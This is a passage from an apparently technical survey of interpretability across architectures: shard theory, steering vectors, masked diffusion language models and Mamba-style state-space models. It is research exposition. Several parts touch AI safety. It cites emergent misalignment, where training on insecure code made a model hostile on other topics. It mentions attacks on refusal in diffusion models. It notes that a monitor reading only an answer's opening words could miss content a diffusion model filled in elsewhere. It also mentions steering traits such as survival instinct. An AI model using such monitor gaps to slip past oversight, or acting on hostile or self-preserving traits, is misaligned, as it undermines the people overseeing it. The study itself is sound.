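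A supporter said a result above 90% would be somewhat surprising and one above 99% very surprising. The supporter and the critic both expected a cheese vector to work on DreamerV3 too. So they disagreed only modestly about the experiment, and it isn't clear that anyone has run it. They disagreed more about where the field was heading. The critic thought stronger agents would look more and more like pure reward maximizers, so that by around human level, treating an agent as pursuing one objective would predict its behaviour better than treating it as a set of shards. The supporter replied that the most capable systems are language models, which rely on fairly simple reinforcement learning and improve largely through more data and weights.

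A high success rate alone wouldn't refute the shard account, because DreamerV3 might have learned a cheese-shard that is active everywhere, or explored more and so had more varied experiences. Researchers would learn more from the mazes it fails in. If cheese that looks close but takes many steps to reach still attracted the mouse, DreamerV3 would share a quirk that the shard account predicts and reward maximization doesn't.

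It also matters when an agent uses its predictions. DreamerV3 trains its actor on imagined sequences, but when acting, it responds to the current state without searching ahead. AlphaZero searches before every move, and its designers built into that search what counts as a win. Turner accepts that an ideal agent that searched all possible futures for the greatest reward would be a reward maximizer. He doubts that AlphaZero is a good example. It plays very well even without search, so he infers that much of its strength comes from what it has learned about which positions are good. Critics answer that with more search, AlphaZero's choices approach the best possible ones, whatever it has learned.

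The argument about "chiseling" therefore applies best to agents like the maze mouse, which act directly on what they have learned. It applies less well the more an agent chooses by searching for actions with high predicted reward. We can't tell which kind an agent is just from its having a world model, since one version of TD-MPC2 earned nearly full reward with a very poor predictor.

### Shards in language models

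The shard account applies to chat assistants only because developers train most of them further with reinforcement learning. These assistants fit the account better than the mouse does in one way, because they learn by both prediction and reinforcement, as Pope and Turner say the brain does, although assistants mostly do one after the other. The mouse learned everything from reward.

But prediction alone also produces behaviour that depends on context. An assistant that behaves well in one setting and badly in another might have shards, or it might be producing different characters, as in the simulator account. Evidence for shards has to connect the behaviour to what the model was rewarded for and in which situations.

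Some people see the success of steering as evidence, because steering began partly with work on the mouse. In January 2023, after trying the cheese vector on only a few mazes, Turner gave a 60% chance that the same kind of edit could quickly change a language model's values. He lowered this to 35% in early March, when some other vectors failed on the mouse, and raised it to 65% a few days later. The blog post proposed that researchers could get a "niceness vector" from a pair of prompts and add it to a model's activations. It also said that subtracting deception this way probably wouldn't work, but might.

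*Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector* followed in May 2023, and a post on steering Llama 2 in January 2024. Later that year, Anthropic released a version of Claude that it had steered to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Research on persona vectors continues this line of work.

Turner got the idea for steering the maze agent from earlier work on finding a direction for truth in language models, and Nishant Subramani and colleagues had already used steering vectors to change the style of a language model's sentences in 2022. The method later carried over from the maze agent to GPT-2-XL, but the shard account did not. GPT-2-XL learned only by predicting text. Since steering works on a model that never received a reward, its success can't show that a model has shards.

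Safety training gives more relevant evidence. Some vision-language models refuse much less often when a harmless picture accompanies the request. This fits the shard account if the models learned to refuse in conversations without pictures, because a shard would then have less influence in a situation unlike those that formed it. But a model can also learn to refuse by imitating example conversations, and those refusals might lapse in unfamiliar situations too. The pattern shows that training in one context doesn't always carry over to another, whether or not the training used reward.

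*Emergent Misalignment* points the other way, because the effects of training GPT-4o on insecure code spread far beyond code. A simple version of the shard account would have predicted a change mainly in how the model writes code. The account allows reinforcement to generalize but doesn't specify how far. The similar experiment with images of faces suggests that the spread also depends on how much of the network the training can change, which isn't part of the account. Neither experiment tests the account directly, because GPT-4o learned to write insecure code from examples, not from reward.

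Even in 2025 and 2026, direct tests on models trained with reward are hard to find. The Sokoban studies look for plans rather than values, and the work on persona vectors doesn't trace traits back to particular rewards. Reasoning models would be good candidates for such a test because reward plays a large part in their training. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning and sometimes stops to correct itself. But noticing an error is a skill, and it doesn't show what the model is trying to achieve. To look for something like the mouse's corner goal, researchers would have to reward a model for correct answers that always share some irrelevant property, such as being short. They would then give it problems where the correct answer is long.

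## What changes when a text model no longer predicts the next token?

Unlike the maze and Sokoban agents, diffusion language models are trained on human text and usually use a transformer. They don't predict the next token, so they come closest to isolating the effect of the training objective. They don't isolate it completely, because a model that fills gaps anywhere in a passage also needs attention that runs in both directions.

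### How masked diffusion writes a sentence

During training, a program takes a real text, picks a number *t* between 0 and 1 at random and hides each token with probability *t*. The model receives what remains and gives probabilities for every hidden token. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, write the penalty as

(1/*t*) Σ −log *p*(*x*ᵢ | visible tokens),

where the sum covers the hidden tokens. Dividing by *t* keeps heavily masked texts, which have more hidden tokens, from dominating the total.

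To write, the model starts with an answer that consists only of gaps. Suppose a user asks about a ferry, and the answer has room for five words:

1. "___ ___ ___ ___ ___". The model predicts all five words at once. Its most confident predictions are "It" in the first gap and "at" in the fourth, so the program fixes these and discards the rest.
2. "It ___ ___ at ___". The model predicts the other three words again, now with two words to go on, and the program fixes "leaves".
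3. "It leaves ___ at ___". The model predicts the last two words, and the program fixes both: "It leaves Dover at noon".

Filling several gaps at once saves time, but the model predicts each word without using the others it fills in the same step. If a sentence is equally likely to end in "New York" or "Los Angeles" and the model fills in both words together, half the results will be "New Angeles" or "Los York".

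LLaDA-8B, which was trained by diffusion from the start, generates text in blocks from left to right and can fill in tokens in any order only within a block. Dream-7B can fill gaps anywhere in a text, but its developers started from the next-token model Qwen2.5-7B, and each position in Dream still predicts the token at the next position.

These models are roughly as capable as next-token models of their size, at least in mathematics. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Dream scored 82% and LLaDA 76% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, compared with 85% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. On the programming problems of HumanEval, Dream scored 60%, LLaDA 37% and LLaMA 66%. Among larger systems, Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, mention Mercury and Google's DiffusionGemma, and Wang and colleagues cite a version of LLaDA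 with 100 billion weights. Google promotes DiffusionGemma for generating text four times faster, but speed is little evidence of how its ability compares with that of the leading assistants. Most studies of internals use models with 7 or 8 billion weights, or much smaller ones.

### A distribution over texts or a process in time?

One can build up the probability of a text in any order. For two words,

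P(*A*, *B*) = P(*A*) · P(*B* | *A*) = P(*B*) · P(*A* | *B*).

A next-token model learns factors of the first kind, and a diffusion model learns both kinds. If both models were perfect and sampled one token at a time from their predicted probabilities, they would produce any given text equally often. Similarly, a perfect video diffusion model and a perfect next-frame predictor would generate the same clips. The penalty for each hidden token is also smallest when the model predicts the true probabilities. For masked text, this resolves the question mark that janus put next to diffusion models.

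Claims about the distribution should therefore still hold when the objective changes. One model can still produce many characters with opposed goals, a prompt can still select among them, and facts the prompt leaves open can still differ between runs. The argument that the model gains nothing by steering the text also holds, because the model's predictions don't change the hidden words.

Claims about a process are less secure. janus's law of physics carries a situation forward from the present moment, but a half-filled passage has no present moment. In a detective story, the program may fix the murderer's name before any of the clues, and the clues then have to fit it. Similarly, when an assistant explains its reasoning, the program could fix the answer first, and then the written reasoning can't have led to it. In a next-token model, reasoning that comes before the answer at least could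 have led to it.

How much of this matters depends on the order in which the model fills in tokens. When LLaDA works in blocks of 32 tokens, it still produces a 256-token answer in eight stages, and a conversation still proceeds turn by turn. Catruna and Radoi also cite theoretical work that treats masked diffusion as predicting one token at a time in a learned order. On that view, the model still produces a rollout, but its order need not follow the order of events in the story.

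Being able to generate tokens in any order also weakens Yudkowsky's objection that a predictor may have to factor a number that the text's writer got by multiplying two primes. A diffusion model can write the primes first and then fill in the product. But training will sometimes hide the primes and show the product, so the model is still trained on factoring too.

Real models aren't perfect, and the order in which they fill the gaps changes what they write. Wang and colleagues gave Dream 800 questions from GSM8K and had it fix one token at each of 128 steps. It solved 8% when the program chose the gaps at random, and 56% or 59% when it started with the most confident predictions, depending on how confidence was measured. Part of this difference may come from how the program picks words, since always taking the most probable word makes the order matter even for a perfect model. Still, anyone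 who makes a claim about what Dream would write has to specify the order.

### No single place to measure

A diffusion model has no single next token to check, so researchers have to choose which gap to measure and at which denoising step. A change that has no effect at one step may matter several steps later. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) adapts the logit lens by applying it at every denoising step as well as every layer in four diffusion models.

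In an ordinary language model, the activations at a word don't change once computed, because the word can't attend to later ones. With two-way attention, they can change as other words are filled in. In Dream, Wang and colleagues found that features in the deep layers kept changing at a position after the program had fixed its token, especially when the program prioritized the gaps where the model was most confident. A feature's activity at a word therefore depends on the step at which it is measured.

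### Induction in both directions

Catruna and Radoi made the closest comparison of next-token prediction and masked diffusion. They trained small transformers without MLPs on the same web text, varying only the objective and the direction of attention. They then tested for induction, the copying mechanism that Elhage and colleagues had found, using sequences of 256 random tokens repeated once. They measured how much the repetition raised the log probability of the right token.

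Induction appeared in both kinds of model, and in both it needed at least two layers. The two-layer diffusion models copied about equally well from an earlier or a later occurrence, with scores of 4.13 and 4.07. A score of 4.13 means repetition made the correct token about 62 times as probable.

The circuit resembles the one in next-token models, but it also uses the token to the right of the gap. In the first layer, one head copies information from the token to the left of the gap and another from the token to the right. Heads in the second layer use this information to find the matching place elsewhere and copy the token there. When Catruna and Radoi built prompts in which the left neighbour indicated one answer and the right neighbour another, the model gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Removing either first-layer head made the model favour the answer supported by the other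 head.

A next-token model can search for an earlier "Mrs" because its current token is "Mrs". A gap contains only a mask, which is the same everywhere, so the diffusion model has to build its search entirely from the neighbouring tokens. With only the four tokens to the left of the gap visible nearby, the diffusion model scored 2.23 on copying, compared with 3.46 for the next-token model. It scored higher than the next-token model only when both sides were visible.

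The diffusion models also represented the fraction of the whole text that is hidden, which is not useful for next-token prediction. The input does not state this fraction, but after the first attention layer a linear probe could read it at any single position, with an R² of 0.82 to 0.91 (1 is perfect). Changing the activations along the direction that represents this fraction made the model's predictions less certain, as more masking does. The edit reproduced 40% of the effect of masking on average, with a range of 13% to 88% across the six models.

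This is good evidence that induction doesn't depend on next-token prediction, and that the objective affects how a network builds it. The models were tiny and the test used random tokens, so it remains open whether the same circuit supports learning from examples in LLaDA or Dream.

### Attention without a fixed anchor

In most next-token transformers, many heads put a large share of their attention on one nearly meaningless token, usually the first, called an attention sink. Rulli and colleagues found sinks in LLaDA, Dream and a third diffusion model, MMaDA, but in the first two the sinks move as the model fills in the text. LLaDA's sinks tend to sit on punctuation, white space and masks, while Dream's often start at the rightmost mask and shift left. MMaDA's mostly stay in place, so diffusion doesn't necessarily make sinks move.

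When Rulli and colleagues blocked attention to the strongest sink, LLaMA's score on GSM8K fell from 85% to 2%, while Dream lost three points and LLaDA one. With ten sinks blocked, Dream still scored 75% and LLaDA 55%. The researchers suggest that two-way attention gives the information other routes, and that a disturbed prediction becomes less confident, so the program fills in that blank later. The comparison isn't exact because they had to locate the sinks differently in LLaMA, but the difference between 2% and 79% is far too large for that to matter much.

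Some properties carry over from next-token models. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), the moving sink has the smallest norm of all tokens, as the fixed sink does in those models. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, also report that shallow layers use the shifting anchors to build a framework for the text, while deeper layers attend more to content.

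### What retraining keeps

Since Dream began as Qwen2.5, researchers can check which of Qwen's circuits it still uses. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, did this for Dream and for DiffuLLaMA, which began as LLaMA-2. For each task, they estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the answer and kept the 1,000 that contributed most.

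In two of the tasks, the words before the answer are enough to determine it. One is to work out who received something in a short story with two names, and the other is to give a year later than a stated one. In the other two tasks, the answer depends on the whole sequence. One is Countdown, which is to reach a target number using arithmetic, such as 22 from 3, 5 and 7, and the other is to restore a missing phrase. The table shows the paper's overlap scores converted into numbers of shared connections.

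| Task | Diffusion model | Connections shared with the original, of 1,000 | Average layer, original | Average layer, diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who received it | Dream | about 320 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Who received it | DiffuLLaMA | about 160 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| A later year | Dream | about 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| A later year | DiffuLLaMA | about 100 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Dream | about 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
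| Countdown | DiffuLLaMA | about 60 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Missing phrase | Dream | about 370 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Missing phrase | DiffuLLaMA | about 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining keeps the old mechanism where it suits the task and reorganizes it where the task depends on the whole text. The change in depth supports this, since the important connections moved about ten layers earlier in both models on the last two tasks. The overlaps support it less well, since Dream shares more connections with Qwen on the missing phrase than on the story with two names. The shared connections do matter, at least on that story, where deleting them cut accuracy to 28%, while deleting the same number of unshared ones left it at 92%.

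The reorganization seems to help, because Dream solved 48% of the Countdown problems and Qwen solved 24%. But Kong and colleagues point out that the objective, the generation method and the training data all changed at once, so the new objective may not be the cause. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) calls separating these factors a central challenge and therefore includes LLaDA, which was never trained to predict the next token, alongside Dream.

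### Steering, refusal and characters

Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on two diffusion models, Dream and LLaDA, and on two next-token models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. They found readable features in the diffusion models and report that steering with them often works better than steering in the next-token models. In the deepest layer they tested, Dream's best steering score was 0.38 and Qwen's was −0.02.

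The score combines how strongly the intended concept appears with how fluent the text remains. On concept strength alone, Dream and Qwen differed by at most 0.02 in the first four of the six layers, and Dream pulled ahead only in the last two. Dream was also steered again at each of 30 denoising steps, while Wang and colleagues describe steering Qwen in a single pass. The result shows that steering works without next-token prediction, but not that diffusion models represent concepts more cleanly.

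Refusal seems to work similarly in masked diffusion models and next-token models. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) found that refusal depends on roughly one direction, most clearly in two versions of LLaDA, though that direction had no reliable effect in a next-token model. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that signs of refusal are concentrated in the early denoising steps and at the beginning of the answer, and that the tokens fixed early strongly influence whether the model refuses. Fixing a persistent sign of refusal early on made attacks on LLaDA and Dream succeed less often. A next-token model writes the beginning of its answer first, but a diffusion model can fill in later parts before the beginning, so a monitor that reads only the opening words could miss what happened earlier elsewhere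 in the answer.

No one seems to have published tests of persona vectors or emergent misalignment in diffusion language models. On the persona accounts, a model's cast of characters is a property of the text distribution and doesn't depend on the order of writing. These accounts therefore predict fairly clearly that LLaDA, if trained on code with hidden security flaws, would give hostile answers on other topics, as GPT-4o did. Dream would be a poorer choice for this experiment because it may have inherited its characters from Qwen.

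## What takes the place of attention in recurrent and state-space models?

Diffusion language models keep the transformer but change the training objective. Mamba and most of its relatives are still trained to predict the next token, but they replace the transformer. The simulator and shard accounts don't depend on the transformer, so removing attention mainly tests the mechanistic account, whose best-known circuits in language models consist of attention heads.

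### How attention reads the past

An attention head turns the vector at each position into three shorter vectors: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To compute its output at position *i*, it compares that position's query with the keys of the same position and all earlier ones, then mixes their values:

*y*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ, where *w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*).

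Here *d* is the number of entries in a key, and both sums run from position 1 to position *i*. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. Together, these two operations are called softmax. If the scores *q* · *k* / √*d* for three positions are 0, 1 and 2, the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

An attention head keeps every key and value, so a query at position 5,000 can retrieve a name from position 3 even if nothing in between used it. Gu and Dao (2023) write in *Mamba* that attention is both effective and inefficient because it doesn't compress its context at all.

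### A state that carries the past

In place of stored keys and values, a state-space layer has its fixed-size state *h*, which it updates and then reads at every step:

*h*ₜ = *a*ₜ *h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ *x*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *c*ₜ *h*ₜ

The input at step *t* is *x*ₜ. The number *a*ₜ sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, *b*ₜ sets how strongly it writes the new input into the state, and *c*ₜ sets how it reads the updated state.

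Earlier state-space models used the same *a*, *b* and *c* at every step, so a filler word had the same effect on memory as a name. A Mamba layer instead computes *b*, *c* and a step size Δ from each token's current vector, then sets *a* = exp(Δ*A*), where *A* is a number learned in training. As Danielle and Paulo explain in their introduction to Mamba for interpretability researchers, *A* is always negative and Δ always positive, which keeps *a* between 0 and 1. With *A* = −1, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the state and a step size of 3 keeps 5%. The layer also multiplies *b* by Δ, so a larger step size both erases more of the past and adds more of the current token to the state. A step size near zero leaves the state almost unchanged, which lets the layer skip filler words such as "um".

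Gu and Dao tested this on a task in which a model has to copy certain tokens scattered at random among filler. A model with fixed *a*, *b* and *c* scored 18%, and the same design scored 97% when these values depended on the input.

A real layer runs many of these recurrences side by side. In the Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights, each layer has 5,120 channels, each with a state of 16 numbers, for a total of 81,920 numbers. A standard attention layer on an equally wide residual stream would store that many after 16 tokens and add another 5,120 with each further token.

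### The implicit attention reading

Every state contains the one before it, so we can substitute backwards to the start. Beginning from an empty state, the third output is

*y*₃ = *c*₃ (*a*₃ *a*₂ *b*₁ *x*₁ + *a*₃ *b*₂ *x*₂ + *b*₃ *x*₃).

For a simple case, let every *b* and *c* be 1, with *a*₂ = 0.5 and *a*₃ = 0.9. After step 2 the state is 0.5*x*₁ + *x*₂. Step 3 multiplies this by 0.9 and adds *x*₃, so the output is 0.45*x*₁ + 0.9*x*₂ + *x*₃. It is a weighted sum of the inputs so far, with weights of 0.45, 0.9 and 1. In general, the weight of input *j* in output *i* is

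*w*ᵢⱼ = *c*ᵢ (*a*ᵢ *a*ᵢ₋₁ … *a*ⱼ₊₁) *b*ⱼ.

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived these weights and proposed reading them as a form of attention, with *c*ᵢ as the query and *b*ⱼ as the key. When a channel's state has 16 numbers, the formula gives one product for each, and the weight is their sum. Without the decay factor in each product, the weight would be the dot product of *c*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ, and attention also starts with the dot product of a query and a key.

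The reading doesn't fit every recurrent network. If *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed, the weights depend only on the distance between two tokens. An LSTM, the standard recurrent network before transformers, computes what it writes to its state partly from its own previous output, so the state isn't a weighted sum of the inputs alone.

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, started from attention, dropped the softmax, and multiplied each query-key score by the product of the decays between the two positions. A program can compute the resulting layer, which their model Mamba-2 uses, either as a table of weights for every pair of positions or as a recurrence, with the same output. The softmax prevents this equivalence in ordinary attention. Unlike a transformer, Mamba doesn't compute the weights between tokens when it generates text. It runs the recurrence, so an analyst has to reconstruct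 the weights.

### Do explanations based on these weights work?

Ali and colleagues tested the reading on image classifiers that process a picture as a sequence of patches. They used the weights to rank the pixels by relevance, then masked them starting from either the most or the least relevant. If the ranking is right, masking the most relevant pixels first should reduce accuracy sharply, while masking the least relevant first should reduce it only slightly. They ran the same test on a vision transformer, using its own attention weights.

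The same three researchers soon found their first version incomplete, because the recurrence is only one part of a Mamba block (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024, *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*). A short convolution, which mixes each token with its recent neighbours, and an activation function come before the recurrence. After it, a gate multiplies the output by numbers computed from the current token. The researchers included all of these in the weights and repeated the test. The scores below measure the area under the accuracy curve as the share of pixels removed rises from 10% to 90%. The attribution method combines the weights with gradients for the predicted class.

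| Ranking method | Masked first | Transformer | Mamba, recurrence only | Mamba, whole block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | Most relevant (lower is better) | 20.7 | 17.3 | 13.3 |
| Weights alone | Least relevant (higher is better) | 40.8 | 34.0 | 47.7 |
| Attribution | Most relevant (lower is better) | 15.4 | 16.6 | 11.4 |
| Attribution | Least relevant (higher is better) | 48.1 | 39.6 | 51.3 |

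The comparison with the transformer is hard to interpret. Ali and colleagues warn that such scores don't show that one model is more explainable than another, and they suspect that Mamba is simply more sensitive to blacked-out patches. The comparison between the two Mamba columns is sounder because it concerns the same kind of model, and because the fuller weights did better in both orders, which greater sensitivity couldn't produce.

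In another test, Wolf and colleagues measured how well the highlighted region overlapped the object in the picture. The overlap was 62.5% with the whole block and 53.2% with the recurrence alone. Leaving out only the convolution lowered it to 50.6%, so an analyst who treats Mamba's recurrence as the whole layer misses a good deal.

The rewriting is weak evidence that Mamba works like attention. Mamba's activation function multiplies a number by a function of that number, and any such product can be written as an input times an input-dependent weight. Wolf and colleagues use this step. The masking tests show that the weights track which inputs matter, but they don't show what the model does with those inputs. Attention maps in transformers have the same weakness.

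### Where the likeness ends

Mamba's weights aren't normalised. In the example above they add up to 2.35, and a weight can be negative because *b* and *c* can be. Unlike in attention, a weight can rise without others falling, so a value of 0.45 means little until one knows the others. All of a channel's weights can also fall towards zero when it has nothing to retrieve. An attention head's weights must still add up to 1 in that case, and Dao and Gu mention attention sinks as one of the problems that others have traced to the softmax.

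Some related models do normalise their weights. The version of RWKV that Wolf and colleagues analysed divides by the sum of its weights, but the later RWKV-6 doesn't, according to a comparison of update rules in *OSDN* (2026). Dao and Gu tried adding such a division to Mamba-2 and found that it made most variants unstable.

Mamba also has a separate set of weights for every channel, while an attention head applies one set to its whole value vector. Ali and colleagues compare a tiny vision Mamba with 384 channels to a similar transformer with 3 heads. Mamba's sets of weights are related, because all channels in a layer share the parts of *b* and *c* that act as key and query. The channels differ only in how fast they forget and how strongly they write. Ali and colleagues averaged over the channels to get a single map, and this averaging can hide a few channels that behave unlike the rest.

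The most consequential difference is in memory. In the example, the inputs *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1 give a state of 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 after the second step. The inputs *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 2 also give a state of 2, so the two histories are indistinguishable from then on. From step 2 onwards, *x*₁ also always has half the weight of *x*₂, because each later step scales both equally. An attention head, by contrast, could ignore *x*₁ at step 3 and return to it at step 4.

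Mamba has more freedom than this because it keeps 16 numbers per channel that fade at different rates, but its freedom is still limited. Suppose a prompt contains a long phone book followed by one name. A transformer can look up the number after it reads the name, but Mamba must have stored the number before anything indicated that it would be needed. Dao and Gu found that, on this type of recall task, Mamba-2 kept improving as they raised the state from 16 numbers per channel to 64 and then 256.

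Some newer recurrent layers make better use of their limited state by overwriting old information. *PACE* (2026) describes the gated delta rule, in which the layer computes what its state returns for a new key and writes only the difference between that and the new value. If a text describes a shop as closed and later as open, the second fact can replace the first instead of being added to it. The output is still a weighted sum of past values, but a product of matrices replaces the product of decays, so the weight of the first fact now depends on how closely later keys resemble its own.

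### Which tools carry over?

Mamba keeps the additive residual stream, so probes, sparse autoencoders, steering vectors and methods that split the output into contributions from each layer need no new theory. Activation patching by layer and token also works on Mamba, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) uses it to find where the model recalls facts. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) similarly patches and deletes chosen activation dimensions.

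Steering a model by adding a vector at a single token may work less well in Mamba than in a transformer. Later tokens in a transformer can attend to that position at any distance, but in Mamba the change reaches them only through the state and the short convolution, so it may fade before it affects the output. Adding the vector at every token avoids this problem.

Head-by-head circuit analysis doesn't carry over to the original Mamba, which has no heads with separate queries. Elhage and colleagues could describe induction in transformers as an interaction between heads because each head has its own rule for which positions to attend to. With the attention pattern held fixed, each head also applies only linear operations to the information it moves. Mamba's block combines the roles of an attention layer and an MLP, so it doesn't cleanly separate moving information from processing it. Even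 with the recurrence's weights frozen, the activation function and the gate keep the block non-linear.

Mamba-2 brings back something like heads, in groups of usually 64 or 128 channels that share one decay. In the standard design all heads use the same *b* and *c*, so they can differ in what information they carry and how long they keep it, but not in the criteria for retrieving it. Dao and Gu compared several ways of sharing components between heads, and this design gave the best predictions for models of about the same size.

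Attention knockout stops one position from attending to another. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) does the equivalent by using the implicit weights to cut the link between two chosen tokens. In the worked example, cutting the link from step 1 to step 3 removes 0.45*x*₁ from the third output but leaves *x*₁ in the state for step 4. The analyst has to compute the output from the weights instead of running the recurrence, because removing *x*₁ from the state at step 3 would also remove it from step 4. Some information from the first token may still reach the third output, because the convolution usually spans four tokens and *x*₂ therefore already contains some of it.

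Relevance propagation, which passes a model's output score back through the layers to find which inputs produced it, needs new rules for Mamba. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) attributes this need to the gate, the activation function and the input-dependent recurrence, and notes that few studies have examined explanations of Mamba thoroughly.

### Patching a position or patching the state

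To locate information in Mamba, a researcher can patch the residual stream at a chosen token or a layer's state after that token. Patching the residual stream changes what that token writes, while patching the state replaces everything the layer has stored up to that point.

Suppose a model answers a question about a story, and replacing its state after the second sentence with the state from another run changes the answer. The decisive fact was in the state, but it could have come from either sentence. Patching a single token is more precise, but the effect may be small if other tokens contributed the same fact. *Towards Universality* (2024) combines the two methods by first patching the state in each layer to find the layer that matters, then patching the contributions of single positions to that layer's state. The second step is possible because the state is a sum of these contributions.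 If the state includes the terms 0.45*x*₁ and 0.9*x*₂, for example, one could replace the first and leave the second unchanged.

Each layer has its own state, so patching one leaves the others with the original history. If a researcher copies the states of all layers from a run on another text, along with the last few inputs to each convolution, the model continues as though it had read that text. In a transformer, the researcher would have to copy the keys and values of every earlier token, so the amount to copy grows with the length of the text. The fixed-size state could help someone monitor what a model remembers, since all information from the distant past has to pass through it. But it isn't necessarily easy to interpret, because it has to hold information about many tokens at once and different histories can produce the same state.

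### What a hybrid offers the analyst

In a hybrid model, attention layers and recurrent layers share one residual stream, usually with several recurrent layers for each attention layer. In many hybrids, the recurrent layers use linear attention, which stores its state as a table of numbers.

Adding a few attention layers to a state-space model can improve its predictions. Dao and Gu trained models with 48 layers and 350 million weights and measured their perplexity, a score for prediction error in which lower is better. Mamba-2 alone reached 8.60, a transformer of the same size reached 8.68, and a model combining Mamba-2 layers with six attention layers reached 8.26. Dao and Gu suggest that the recurrent layers do the general processing, while attention retrieves earlier tokens so that the state doesn't have to hold everything.

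In a hybrid model's attention layers, an analyst can again examine heads that have their own queries and weights that add up to 1, and there are fewer such layers to search than in a transformer. These layers also ease the memory limit of the recurrent layers. Their keys and values come from the residual stream at each earlier position, so they can recover information that has since faded from the recurrent states.

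In models that combine attention layers with recurrent layers, the recurrent layers apparently help determine which item the attention layers retrieve. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) tests whether the attention layers alone can explain retrieval, and *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that they can. In the 2026 paper, removing just the earliest linear-attention layer cut retrieval accuracy to 5% or less, even with all attention layers intact. Removing an early layer could break a model for other reasons, but the paper also reports that transplanting a recurrent state changed which item the attention layer retrieved.

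The state-space blocks in a hybrid may also change the representations that attention reads. On the synthetic tasks in *Retrievit* (2026), hybrids beat both transformers and pure state-space models at retrieving n-grams (short runs of tokens), but transformers remained better at position retrieval. The paper attributes the transformers' advantage to the hybrids' state-space blocks, which give nearby positions similar representations and so make an exact lookup harder. An attention map from a hybrid can therefore show which position a head reads, but an analyst also has to patch the recurrent states to find out why.

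## Do the same features and circuits appear in state-space models?

Mamba and the Pythia transformers make an unusually clean comparison because they were trained on the same text, the Pile, with the same tokens and objective. If a feature or circuit appears in only one of them, the difference in architecture is the first explanation to consider.

### Steering and early predictions

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025), in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three transformer methods on Mamba and RWKV. The first was steering, which they tested with multiple-choice questions about seven kinds of behaviour, such as whether the model consents to being changed. For each behaviour, they averaged the difference in the residual stream between answers that show it and answers that don't. They then added this vector at various layers and strengths and measured how much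 more or less likely the behaviour became.

For a fair comparison, the researchers paired a Mamba model of 2.8 billion weights with BTLM, a transformer of 3 billion weights trained on the same text. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. It had little or no effect on several behaviours, including flattery and refusal. Among models with about 7 billion weights, RWKV responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours, but more steadily. The two models had different chat training, however, so the architecture may not be the reason. All these figures come from whichever layer worked best, which makes steering look more effective than it would with a layer chosen in advance.

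The residual stream results don't support Paulo and colleagues' expectation that recurrent models would be easier to steer because they compress everything they remember into a state. The researchers then computed a steering vector for the state itself. It worked, and using both vectors together had a slightly larger effect than using one, but less than the sum of their separate effects. They suggest that changing the residual stream already alters the state, so the second vector adds less.

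Their examples of state steering are more striking than the averages. They asked RWKV for a story about dogs and changed its state once, just before the reply, by adding the difference between "Use French" and "Write in English". RWKV told the story in French. A vector for hate instead of love produced a story about sullen dogs with scorched fur. A single change to the state can influence a whole passage, whereas researchers usually add a residual stream vector again at every token. But they give only a few chosen examples and no success rate.

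*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* uses steering for a different purpose, to improve performance. In one layer of Mamba-130M, it multiplies 435 of the 768 activation dimensions by 5 and another 155 by 2. Similar edits to seven state-space models reportedly raised benchmark scores by 8.27% on average. This result is hard to interpret because deleting dimensions of the same type also seemed to help, raising next-token accuracy from 63.5% to 78% in another of the paper's tests. The paper also gives Mamba's average gain as 23.32% and its biggest gain as 17.5%, which can't both be right if they measure the same thing.

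The second method that Paulo and colleagues tried, the tuned lens, reads a prediction from a middle layer. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix *W* to the layer's activations *h* directly. The tuned lens first corrects them with a linear map that it learns for each layer:

prediction = LayerNorm(*A h* + *b*) *W*.

*A* and *b* are trained so that the result resembles the model's final prediction. In three sizes of Mamba and one RWKV model, these predictions improved steadily from layer to layer, as they do in transformers. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lens returned the input token. This happens because Mamba, like some transformers, uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, not because it is recurrent.

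Neither result is very surprising, since both methods need only a residual stream. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), mentions that the tuned lens drew partly on work from 2016 that read predictions from the middle layers of image classifiers. The idea that a network refines a guess layer by layer therefore doesn't depend on text or attention.

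### The right answer behind a false one

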